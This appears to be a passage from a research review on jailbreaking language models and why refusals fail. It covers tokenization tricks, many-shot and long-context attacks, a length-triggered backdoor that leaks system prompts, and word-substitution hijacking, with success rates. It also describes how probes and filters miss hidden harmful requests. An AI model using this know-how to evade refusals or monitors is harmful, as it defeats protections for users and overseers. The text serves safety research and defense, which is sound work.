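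Look-alike tokens may be easier to block than the rest of the attack. A platform could strip ordinary tokens that are close to control tokens, or split them into smaller pieces, as GlitchPatch does with glitch tokens. If these tokens are under-trained, they are rare in normal text, and blocking them would affect few users.

### The same text in different tokens

A second attack leaves the text of a harmful request unchanged and alters only how it is divided into tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin". Models learn from text divided the standard way, but they can still understand other divisions. On a small set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only gradually as the division moved further from the standard one.

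Refusals were less robust. The researchers searched for divisions that made a model more likely to begin a compliant answer. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to relevant answers that were not refusals. For three sets of harmful requests, the table compares the standard division with the one they found.

| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 → 0.275 | 0.176 → 0.517 | 0.272 → 0.451 |
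| Gemma 2 | 0.020 → 0.150 | 0.042 → 0.104 | 0.219 → 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 → 0.214 | 0.036 → 0.238 | 0.231 → 0.370 |

The method scored higher than the three established attacks on Llama 3, but lower than one of them, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), on Gemma 2. GCG uses gradients to optimize a string of tokens added to the request. Combining methods sometimes worked best. On OLMo 2 with AdvBench, AutoDAN, which adds text before and after the request, scored 0.239 alone and 0.670 when the researchers also changed the division.

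The same divisions also made safety filters miss more requests. LlamaGuard's miss rate rose from 3.3% to 16.2% on AdvBench, from 9% to 16% on Malicious and from 33.3% to 55.6% on Masterkey. ShieldGemma missed 53% to 80% of the requests in their standard form and 63% to 87% after the change.

This is the reverse of a harmful near-collision, because the two inputs are the same text and need the same treatment, but the model refuses one and may answer the other. In Jacobsen and colleagues' terms, the model is too sensitive rather than too invariant. The unusual division into tokens could still move a harmful request close to harmless ones in the features the refusal mechanism uses. Geh and colleagues did not measure hidden states, so their results cannot show whether this happens.

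The researchers attribute the weakness to safety training using far less data than the earlier stage of training. The earlier stage uses so much text that a model learns roughly what a word means however it is split into tokens, but safety training covers only the standard split. They suggest including safety in the earlier stage, but did not test this.

A simpler defense is for the service to accept only text and tokenize it itself, which prevents the attack completely. Services that accept tokens can convert them to text and tokenize that text again, although this can lose information when several tokens stand for the same string. Neither measure protects an open model, because an attacker who runs the model controls its input.

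### Many-shot jailbreaking

Research on using long prompts to weaken refusals grew after *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the actual request at the end. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five dialogues but worked consistently with 256.

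Its effectiveness followed a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

−average log P(harmful answer) = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *K*

Here *C*, α and *K* are constants fitted to the data, and a smaller left-hand side means a more probable answer. If *K* is 0 and α is 0.5, using four times as many examples halves the left-hand side, so a probability of 1% becomes 10%.

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt, so they suspect that the jailbreak works through the same ability. Standard safety training made a harmful answer less likely when there were no examples, but it did not slow the rise in risk as examples were added.

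One of their variations resembles MetaBreak. They replaced the user and assistant labels with other words, and over many examples the new labels' internal representations came to resemble those of the real ones. The words' embeddings did not change, so the resemblance came from the context. But it is unlikely to be the main cause of the jailbreak, because the new labels seemed to make the attack more effective than the real ones. The researchers suggest this was because the unfamiliar format differed more from the models' safety training.

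Later experiments cast doubt on the idea that models must learn from harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material. In Llama models, harmless questions and answers, meaningless text, and a single example repeated many times all worked at least as well as harmful questions and answers. However, these prompts also contained an instruction designed to weaken refusals, and the models mostly resisted when the instruction was harmless. The filler may therefore strengthen an existing jailbreak but not be enough on its own.

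### Harmful requests in long, harmless texts

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, used no examples of harmful behavior at all. Their attack, NINJA, places a harmful request at the beginning of a prompt and follows it with thousands of tokens of harmless text on a related topic. They tested it on 80 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks:

| Model | Success without added text | Success with NINJA |
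|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

Mistral refused less often as the text grew, but it also became worse at carrying out the requests.

In prompts with 20,000 tokens of added text, the attack worked best when the request came first. As the request moved toward the end, Llama refused more often and complied less often. Qwen was least likely to give a harmful answer when the request was in the middle, apparently because it often overlooked the request. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers place user requests at the end of long prompts.

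#### Could aliasing or a near-collision be the cause?

Shah and colleagues did not run either of the following experiments. The first would test for position aliasing by leaving the text unchanged and altering only the position numbers that the model assigns to its tokens. If aliasing were the cause, refusals should weaken at the distances where attention scores tie. The second would test for a near-collision by putting a harmful and a harmless request before the same long text and comparing the last-token states. For a near-collision to be the cause, the states would have to become too similar for the refusal mechanism to distinguish, and moving them apart would have to restore the refusal.

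Some of their results are evidence against aliasing. Text on a related topic weakened Llama's refusals much more than unrelated web code did. Distance alone cannot explain this difference, but aliasing is still possible because it also depends partly on the content of the queries and keys. The successful attacks probably did not involve a near-collision for the whole model either. The model answered the harmful request in detail, so its states must still have contained information about it. At most, the refusal mechanism could no longer detect the harm.

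#### Other explanations

Shah and colleagues suggest one alternative explanation, dilution of attention, in which related text draws attention away from the harmful request, while unrelated text receives little attention. This fits Xiang's finding that a prompt's opening influences later states less as more text follows. Diluted attention could also lead to a near-collision for the refusal mechanism, so the two explanations are compatible.

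But dilution alone does not explain the results of Kim and colleagues. Success rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompts grew, and rose again near the maximum length. If refusals failed only because the request's share of attention shrank, success should have risen steadily. Kim and colleagues also put the harmful request at the end, where NINJA works worst, and found that meaningless filler was effective. The two attacks may therefore work in different ways.

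Safety training on short prompts is another possible cause. A model usually learns to refuse in conversations where the refusal comes immediately after the harmful request. NINJA puts thousands of tokens between the request and the response, which safety training may not have covered. If this is the cause, adding long prompts to the training should help. In a similar experiment, Anil and colleagues trained models to respond safely to many-shot attacks, but the attacks still worked when the prompts were long enough.

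Learning from examples could still explain many-shot jailbreaking, where the harmful dialogues show the model what to do. It cannot explain NINJA, whose added text contains no dialogues to imitate. Kim and colleagues suggest more broadly that a long series of answered questions teaches a model to answer whatever comes next. That would explain why harmless examples work, but not why continuous meaningless text also works.

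### Moving an attack within a short prompt

Position also matters in prompts that lack the thousands of tokens needed for dilution. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) used GCG, which normally adds its optimized tokens after the harmful request. They optimized some strings to go before the request and others to go after it, then tested each string in both places. They targeted five open models with about 7 billion parameters each and used 100 harmful requests.

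The best position depended on the model. With Qwen2.5, strings optimized for the beginning succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 45% for those optimized for the end. With Mistral, strings optimized for the end did better, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 71%.

The researchers also counted an attack as successful if its string worked at either the beginning or the end of the prompt. This raised the success rate of strings optimized for the beginning from 83% to 99% on Vicuna and from 71% to 80% on Mistral, but the gain was at most one percentage point in six of the ten combinations of model and position. The gain was sometimes larger when a string optimized on one model was used against another. Strings optimized on Llama 2 for the end of the prompt succeeded on Vicuna 24% of the time in that position and 73% of the time when either position counted.

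Part of these gains may come from having a second try, since an attack with two chances cannot do worse than the same attack with one. A fair comparison would give the attacker a second try without moving the string, for example by changing it slightly.

Moving a string from before the request to after it changes the string's position numbers, but it also changes the hidden states of both the string and the request, because only the one that comes second can use information from the other. Eddoubi and colleagues did not test aliasing, which would have required changing the position numbers while keeping the tokens in the same order.

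They examined attention instead and found that in successful attacks with the string at the end, the later layers attended more to the string. When the string came first, most layers attended more to the harmful request, yet the attacks still succeeded. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that GCG was more effective at positions where the added tokens received more attention. Attention to the string may help an attack, but it doesn't fully explain why attacks succeed.

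*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) provides causal evidence about attack strings at the end of a prompt. Many of the jailbreaks failed when an experiment blocked the flow of information from the attack string to the control tokens just before the model's answer. Those jailbreaks therefore depend on that path, but information can travel along it without making a harmful prompt's internal state resemble that of a harmless one.

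### A backdoor triggered by length

The clearest evidence that an attack uses positional information comes from a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data. Most backdoors respond to a particular word or phrase, but the one in *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) responds to the length of the input. They trained models to behave normally on short inputs but give the attacker's chosen answer once the input reached a certain number of tokens. In their main tests on four open models, the backdoor worked on more than 96% of the inputs that met this condition. With only 90 poisoned training examples, the average success rate was still 91%.

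The researchers then checked which signal activated the backdoor. They used a version of Gemma 3 that sorted news stories by topic and chose "World" for any input of at least 90 tokens. They gave it stories of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers:

| Change to the position numbers | Share of stories labeled "World" |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| Add 40 or 80 to every position | 24.2% |
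| Double every position | 81.7% |
| Triple every position | 100% |

The unchanged rate of 24.2% matched the natural share of "World" stories. Adding a constant to every position had no effect because it leaves the distances between tokens the same. Adding tokens that the model ignored did not activate the backdoor either. Tripling the positions made even the shortest stories span almost 90 positions, and the backdoor responded as if they were long. The backdoor therefore responds to the distances between tokens, not to the amount of text.

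The NINJA and GCG studies lack this kind of experiment. However, the experiment does not show position aliasing, because this backdoor works only if the model can distinguish short distances from long ones.

The backdoor's length threshold is imprecise. In another test, the backdoor was meant to reveal the system prompt, which contains the developer's hidden instructions, once the user's input reached 64 tokens. It did so in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 35% at 61, and 100% only at 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to rotary position embedding, which represents neighboring positions similarly, so inputs of 61 and 64 tokens were something like a near-collision for the backdoor. Adding training examples close to the threshold made the transition sharper. The representations evidently contained, or could be trained to contain, enough information to separate the lengths, but the original training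 had not taught the model to use it.

Such a backdoor can also activate when an ordinary conversation grows long enough. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to an attacker. It produced the correct message in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and 75% of those with at least 700 tokens, although the second figure comes from only 32 trials. An actual leak would also require software that sends the email without asking the user.

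Existing defenses often missed the backdoor because they look for suspicious words or outputs. A defense that deletes unlikely words reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because it made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. Retraining a model on an unrelated task reduced system prompt leakage to about 40%. Wen and colleagues recommend testing models on inputs with similar content but different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behavior.

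## Do jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless inside the model?

Many successful jailbreaks move a harmful request's internal state toward the states of harmless requests, but usually only part of the way. A common hypothesis is that they work because of this shift. On this view, whether a model refuses a prompt depends on whether the prompt's state lies among those of harmful or harmless prompts, so an attacker only has to shift the state far enough. A successful jailbreak would then be a near-collision between a harmful prompt and harmless ones, with the model's refusal mechanism as the readout.

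Work on the refusal direction supports the hypothesis. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this direction by subtracting a model's average state for harmless prompts from its average state for harmful ones. Removing the direction from the states of chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

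### How far the states move

*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2024) compared failed and successful jailbreaks from GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies.

For each model, the researchers took the last-layer, last-token states of 100 harmful and 100 harmless reference prompts. They reduced each state to two coordinates with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They then placed the jailbreak prompts on the same map and measured how far each group lay along the line from the center of the harmful prompts to the center of the harmless ones.

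The table converts their distances to percentages, with 0% at the harmful center and 100% at the harmless center. For each attack, the first number is the average for failed attempts and the second for successful ones.

| Model | Original requests | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6 | 20 / 50 | 17 / 49 | 59 / 68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 17 / 53 | 35 / 51 | 55 / 59 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28 | 45 / 48 | 41 / 53 | 61 / 64 |
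| Gemma-7B | 10 | 49 / 52 | 23 / 45 | 57 / 55 |

Successful attempts moved farther than failed ones in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was PAIR on Gemma-7B, a model whose states hardly separated harmful from harmless prompts. Some differences were small. With GCG on Llama-3-8B, successful attempts were only 3 percentage points ahead of failed ones. AutoDAN succeeded only once in 100 attempts on that model, so its figure of 53% comes from a single prompt.

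Distance alone does not predict whether a jailbreak succeeds. On Llama-2-7B, failed PAIR prompts moved farther than successful GCG prompts (59% compared with 50%). This may be because Lin and colleagues counted off-topic answers as failures. If PAIR rewrites a request so heavily that it is no longer harmful, its representation belongs with those of harmless requests, and answering it is not a mistake.

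### Differences between layers and attacks

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined every layer of five Llama and Vicuna models under seven attacks. It paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one in similar words, such as a request about stealing personal information with one about protecting it. Probes were trained to tell the two kinds apart from the last-token state. In Llama-2-7B, their accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer onward.

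The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but they were less accurate there, so this is weak evidence that the jailbreaks disguised anything. The later layers are more informative. In the final layers of Llama-2-7B, the probes still classified three attacks as safe, all of which wrap the request in a story or another task, such as completing code. They classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful in those layers.

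The result for PAIR conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding that PAIR prompts moved farthest toward the harmless center in the same model. The two studies used different reference prompts and drew the boundary differently, so whether a jailbreak "looks harmless" depends partly on what researchers compare it with.

*JailbreakScope*, a later paper by He, Wang and colleagues on these experiments, confirms that some successful jailbreaks stay close to the harmful prompts inside the model. In some cases, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. Its internal state before the first word of the response correctly indicated a harmful request, so a near-collision at that point cannot explain the failure.

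The researchers also identified one attention head in Llama-2-7B that promotes words of refusal and another that promotes words of agreement. DeepInception, which embeds the request in layers of fiction, reduced the refusal head's activity to about 10% of its usual level for harmful prompts. GCG left the refusal head's activity unchanged, so its prompts did not resemble harmless ones in that head. But it raised the agreement head's activity to nearly its level for safe prompts. GCG may work by strengthening agreement until it outweighs the refusal.

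Across the five models, jailbreaks that scored as safer on the probes caused larger shifts in the activity of such components, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation was likely from the start, because the researchers chose the components by their effect on words that matched the probes' directions.

### What a two-dimensional map leaves out

States that overlap on a map can be far apart in the full space. In Llama-2-7B, the two coordinates Lin and colleagues used accounted for only about half the variation among the reference prompts. Those coordinates may account for even less of what distinguishes a jailbreak, because the researchers chose them using plain prompts. A string of gibberish or a long story could move a state far in a direction the map omits.

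That distance would not matter if the refusal mechanism responded only to the directions on the map, but a map or a probe cannot show which directions the mechanism uses. He et al. make this point about their own probes. The probes' high accuracy shows that harmful and safe prompts are separable, but not that the model relies on the separation when it refuses.

*Jailbreak Antidote* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) plotted the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B with a different method, t-SNE, which keeps similar states together but distorts larger distances. At layer 4, harmful and harmless prompts were mixed, while GCG and PAIR prompts formed their own clusters, perhaps because of their unusual style. In deeper layers, the attacks lay between the harmful and harmless prompts. This agrees with the halfway positions that Lin and colleagues found, although t-SNE's distortion makes "between" imprecise.

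### Does the movement cause the jailbreak?

Lin and colleagues changed the goal of two attacks to test whether this movement matters. GCG normally searches for a string that makes the model more likely to agree to the request. The new version searched for a string that moved the prompt's internal state toward the center of the harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests on which each version succeeded.

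| Model | GCG | GCG aimed at movement | AutoDAN | AutoDAN aimed at movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 69.4 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.2 | 62.3 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1 | 73.9 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 62.3 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 46.2 |

GCG improved on every model except Vicuna-7B, where it already succeeded almost every time. The results for AutoDAN were mixed, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its reliance on random search. The GCG results are better evidence than the maps because the researchers deliberately tried to move the states, and more jailbreaks succeeded. But they moved the states by changing the text, and this may have affected the model in other ways.

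Moving toward the harmless center was also not enough for a jailbreak to succeed. On Llama-2-7B, the failed prompts from the new version of GCG had moved 64% of the way there, farther than the successful prompts from the ordinary version.

The movement depended heavily on exact wording. When another model paraphrased the prompts, the new version's success rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 75% to 5% in a test of 100 requests. Paraphrasing changed the states' positions on the map much more than it changed the rest of each state. Prompts optimized on Llama-2-7B also succeeded only 1% to 15% of the time on other open models. Lin and colleagues suggest that each model represents harmfulness differently.

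#### Changing the states directly

Shen and colleagues changed the model's internal states directly, without changing the text. They used PCA to find a "safety direction" that separates harmful from harmless prompts, then added a multiple of it to the last token's state at selected layers. Changing only the 5% of coordinates with the largest values in this direction worked about as well as changing all of them.

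Tests of the method covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using ten attacks and 100 harmful requests. The share of attacks each model resisted rose from 69% to 99% in Llama-3-8B, from 55% to 96% in Qwen-2-7B and from 63% to 78% in Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing the states in the opposite direction made the models resist fewer attacks.

These results show that a state's position along this direction affects refusal, but not that jailbreaks succeed by changing that position, because a strong enough push might make a model refuse anything. However, the push hardly affected the quality of answers to ordinary harmless requests in these three models. If the same push makes a model refuse jailbreaks but not ordinary requests, the jailbreaks' states are probably closer to the point at which refusal begins, which would mean the model did not represent them as fully harmless.

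A more specific test would change the model's internal state on a jailbreak prompt only along the refusal direction, resetting that component to its value for the plain request. If the model then refused, the jailbreak would depend on shifting that component. The reverse test would give the plain request the jailbreak's value and check whether the model complies.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

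A model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this by comparing the model's internal state at the last token of the user's request with its state at the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because a chat prompt has control tokens after the user's request.

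At the end of the request, the model's internal states grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were close to other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped by whether the model then accepted the request, and the wrongly accepted harmful requests were close to harmless ones that the model accepted.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in some jailbreaks, where the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. Such a jailbreak is at most a near-collision for the refusal mechanism, not for the whole model, because a probe at the end of the request could still distinguish it from a harmless prompt.

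The model predicts the first word of its answer from the state at the end of the prompt, so this state has to reflect whether the answer will begin with agreement or refusal. A jailbreak and a harmless request may have similar states there because the model has already failed to refuse the jailbreak. The cause would then be earlier, in whatever should have turned the harmfulness signal into a refusal.

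#### Testing the two signals

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the states of harmless requests made models refuse them. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question about whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

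The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment of harm. The second is harder to interpret because "No" can also express refusal. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader noted that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may simply lead the model to produce words associated with refusal. The model may therefore have answered "No" because its judgment had not changed, or because the added direction made that word more likely.

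Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the signals are separate. When the researchers trained models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behavior changed but their internal harmfulness signal stayed largely the same.

#### Attacks that suppress different signals

The separation does not explain every jailbreak in the same way. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in successful jailbreaks of Llama-3.1-8B and found a different pattern for each of three attacks. They found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5-7B.

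| Attack | Method | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Tells the model to play an unrestricted character | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

DAN fits the idea of a near-collision only for the refusal mechanism. CodeAttack fits the original hypothesis best, since its prompts were close to harmless ones on both measures. PAIR fits neither account, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. Activity along the refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal.

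Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that harmful prompts would activate both signals together. This reduced the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 in each model. In Llama, DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful prompts, as they would if the attacks had exploited the gap between the signals. But the training also taught the models to produce refusals directly, which may explain part of the improvement.

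### After the answer begins

A jailbreak has to keep the model from stopping partway through a harmful answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Align in Depth* (also known as *Bleeding Pathways*) that harmful and harmless answers became harder to separate in a model's hidden states as the answers grew longer. If the states become too close for the model to treat them differently, it may fail to stop.

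The researchers also measured the probability that the models gave each token of existing harmful answers. The safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the first token a low probability, but it gave the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as the version without safety training did, and sometimes a higher one. Safety training had mainly affected how answers begin, so an attack that gets past the first few tokens meets little further resistance.

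Their defense, DeepAlign, trains a model to turn from harmful to harmless text partway through an answer. A language model builds the training data by rewriting each harmful question into a harmless one with similar wording and then answering it. The training moves the last-layer states of harmful answers toward states that lead to safer text. The target is a relevant harmless answer instead of a refusal, because an attacker can suppress a single refusal direction.

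Zhang and colleagues tested DeepAlign on two models against six existing attacks and one designed to defeat it. The attacks' success rates were low or close to zero, in some cases up to a hundred times lower than with the best earlier defense. The models also remained useful and refused fewer harmless requests. As with the method of Chua and colleagues, the training did more than separate the states. It also taught the model what to write after a harmful beginning, so the training's success does not prove that the loss of separation had caused the jailbreaks.

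Chua and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this loss of separation. They averaged the states over the first 32 tokens of each answer and found that the harmfulness signal returned during the answer, even if the attack had suppressed it in the prompt. Answers produced by DAN and PAIR had states like those of other harmful answers. CodeAttack answers had a weaker signal but were still separate from harmless ones. Both findings can be true, because a gap can shrink as an answer grows and still be wide enough for researchers to detect. The states would then contain information about harmfulness that doesn't lead the model to stop.

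### A harmless word with a harmful meaning

Doublespeak, an attack introduced by Yona, Sarid and colleagues in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (December 2025), makes the representation of a harmless word resemble that of a harmful one. They replaced the harmful word with the harmless one in a few sentences of context and then in the request. The model infers the intended meaning from the context. In a harmless demonstration, they replaced "cake" with "zebra" in sentences about baking and asked ChatGPT how to make a zebra, and it gave them a cake recipe.

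#### Where the meaning changes

The researchers first applied the output layer of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to its intermediate states for a single prompt. The harmful word became the leading prediction by layer 40 of 80 at the token just before the disguised word, and by layer 55 at the disguised word itself. With the same method, they found no such change in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

For the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers therefore used Patchscopes, which copies a word's state into a separate prompt where the model's task is to repeat words. The word the model produces indicates what the copied state represents. They averaged the results over 29 harmful requests, each with ten sentences of context. The state represented the harmless word in the early layers, and the harmful meaning became dominant in the middle to late layers. The harmless meaning was still dominant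 at layer 12, where the refusal direction has the strongest effect on refusal in this model.

The attack had succeeded on all 29 requests, so the experiment shows that the change in meaning accompanies success, but not whether it also occurs when the attack fails.

#### How often the attack worked

Yona and colleagues used requests from AdvBench, simplified to contain one harmful concept each. An AI judge scored refusals 0% and other answers up to 100%, depending on how specific and convincing they were. The average scores were 88% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 31% for GPT-4o, 16% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for o1. The attack also got past Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, 92% of the time.

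On a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time with a single sentence of context, compared with 28% for the plain request. The paper also gives examples of successful attacks on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but doesn't report success rates for them. FlipAttack, another attack that needs no optimization, had much higher success rates on GPT-4o (98%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (86%).

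The effect of context depended on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest models often failed to understand the substitution and answered literally. The largest model needed only one sentence of context to understand it, but refused more often when given many sentences.

#### Why the model does not refuse

Yona and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. The first is that the refusal mechanism may act mainly on early layers, before the word has taken on its harmful meaning. In those layers, the disguised request would be a near-collision with an innocent request containing the same word, even though the two differ in later layers.

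The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Changing the refusal direction has the greatest effect at layer 12, but that does not prove that refusal is determined there. Patchscopes also measured the state of the disguised word, while Zhao and colleagues found signs that refusal forms at the control tokens after the request. Those tokens can still use the word's harmful meaning in later layers.

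The second explanation is that the word's state mixes both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to produce a harmful answer but too little to trigger a refusal. The researchers cite the results for the largest Gemma model as support, since more context might strengthen the harmful meaning until the model refuses. But more context might also make the harmful meaning appear in earlier layers, which would fit the first explanation equally well.

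Researchers could distinguish between the two by taking the word's state from a late layer and inserting it at an earlier one, before the refusal mechanism acts. If timing is the problem, the model should then refuse. If it still complies, they could strengthen the harmful part of the state without changing the layer and see whether that restores the refusal.

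## How can near-collisions and attacks on them be detected?

Developers can search a model for near-collisions before releasing it and monitor its internal states for signs of an attack while it runs. The table lists the main options.

| When | Check | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Margin test | Sampled prompts whose states are close enough for rounding to merge them |
| Before release | Glitch-token search | Tokens that the model learned badly or cannot repeat |
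| Before release | Attention-score diagnostics, such as RoPE Profiler | Tasks on which attention heads confuse positions or reverse the order of tokens |
| While running | Probe on hidden states | Prompts or answers whose states resemble those of known harmful ones |
| While running | Text classifier | Harmful content in the prompt or the answer |
| While running | Topological test | Unusual shapes in a group of states or in an attention map |

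Pre-release checks cover a sample of prompts or a fixed vocabulary, so they can miss inputs that attackers write later. Runtime monitors examine every prompt, but they look for harmful content or known attacks rather than near-collisions themselves.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. The standard version, as Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe it, is a logistic regression on the states of one layer. Developers build it in four steps:

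1. They collect prompts and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. They run the model on the prompts and save the states at the chosen layer.
3. They fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that harmful prompts get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.
4. They choose a threshold on a separate set of prompts, usually to keep false alarms below a set limit.

The score of a state *h*, and the probability of harm that follows from it, are

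score = *w* · *h* + *b*, probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

For example, let *w* be (2, −1) and *b* be −1. The state (1.5, 0.5) scores 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%, and the state (0.2, 0.4) scores −1, which corresponds to 27%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe flags only the first state.

Probes need little compute because they read internal states the model has already computed. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

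A prompt has one state per token, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. One option, which Anthropic has used, is to average all the states. In long prompts, this has the same weakness as averaging in attention. Suppose a probe gives a score of 10 to each of 100 harmful tokens and −1 to each of 899,900 harmless ones. The average is −0.9988, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt.

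Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this failure in probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts that were mostly code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of these requests, compared with 14% of those in short prompts. For that probe, a long prompt containing a harmful request was a near-collision with a harmless long prompt, even though the states of individual tokens still distinguished them.

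Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average prevents this dilution, but a long prompt also has more tokens that can score high by chance. One probe of this kind missed none of the hidden requests but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, although they had trained it only on short prompts.

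### Separating jailbreaks from harmless prompts

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compared jailbreaks with harmless prompts in eight open models. These included models with and without safety training, an "abliterated" Llama 3.1 8B whose refusal behavior had been removed, and Mamba, which does not use attention.

At each layer, the researchers arranged the states in a three-dimensional table, with axes for prompts, token positions and the coordinates of each state. They approximated this table by a sum of 20 simple patterns, which reduced each prompt to 20 numbers. A small classifier used these numbers to identify jailbreaks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was high in all eight models, even in early layers.

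Kadali and Papalexakis take this as a sign that models encode adversarial intent soon after the embeddings. A simpler explanation is that the classifier learned to recognize the jailbreaks' wording rather than their intent, since most of them told the model to play a character or ignore its rules. The data contained no optimized attacks such as GCG or PAIR, so the scores can't be used to judge whether the method would catch unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak.

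In a second experiment, the researchers used the classifier to interrupt attacks on the abliterated model. They skipped every layer at which the classifier estimated a jailbreak probability above 70%. Of 100 jailbreaks, 78 produced no harmful answer, while 6 of 100 harmless prompts produced disrupted output. Skipping only the attention part of these layers stopped fewer jailbreaks (61) and disrupted the output for more harmless prompts (8).

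The 78% figure is hard to interpret because the researchers counted truncated and incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successes and did not report how many of the jailbreaks would have worked without the intervention. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked were role-play prompts that repeated their instructions throughout.

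### The shape of a group of states

Another approach is to examine the shape that many states form together. Persistent homology, a method from topology, treats each state as a point, places a ball around it, and grows all the balls at the same rate, which *Holes in Latent Space* (Fay, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares to gradually thickening the points. As the balls grow, nearby points join into clusters, and rings of points form loops that later fill in. The method records the ball size at which each cluster merges with another and at which each loop appears and fills in.

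*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026), a later version of that study, applied the method to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. It used more than 62,000 prompts and last-token states from five layers of each model. Some prompts contained an injection, an instruction hidden in a document that the model retrieves. As an example of a backdoor, the researchers also fine-tuned two of the models to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password.

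In one study, researchers drew 64 groups of 4,096 clean states and 64 groups of 4,096 states from prompts with injections for each layer. They summarized the shape of each group in 41 numbers and trained a logistic regression on the least redundant of them. The regression classified every test group correctly in all six models. Groups with injections were generally more spread out and had fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. The classifier also scored perfectly on the backdoored models, but there the changes in shape were less consistent from layer to layer.

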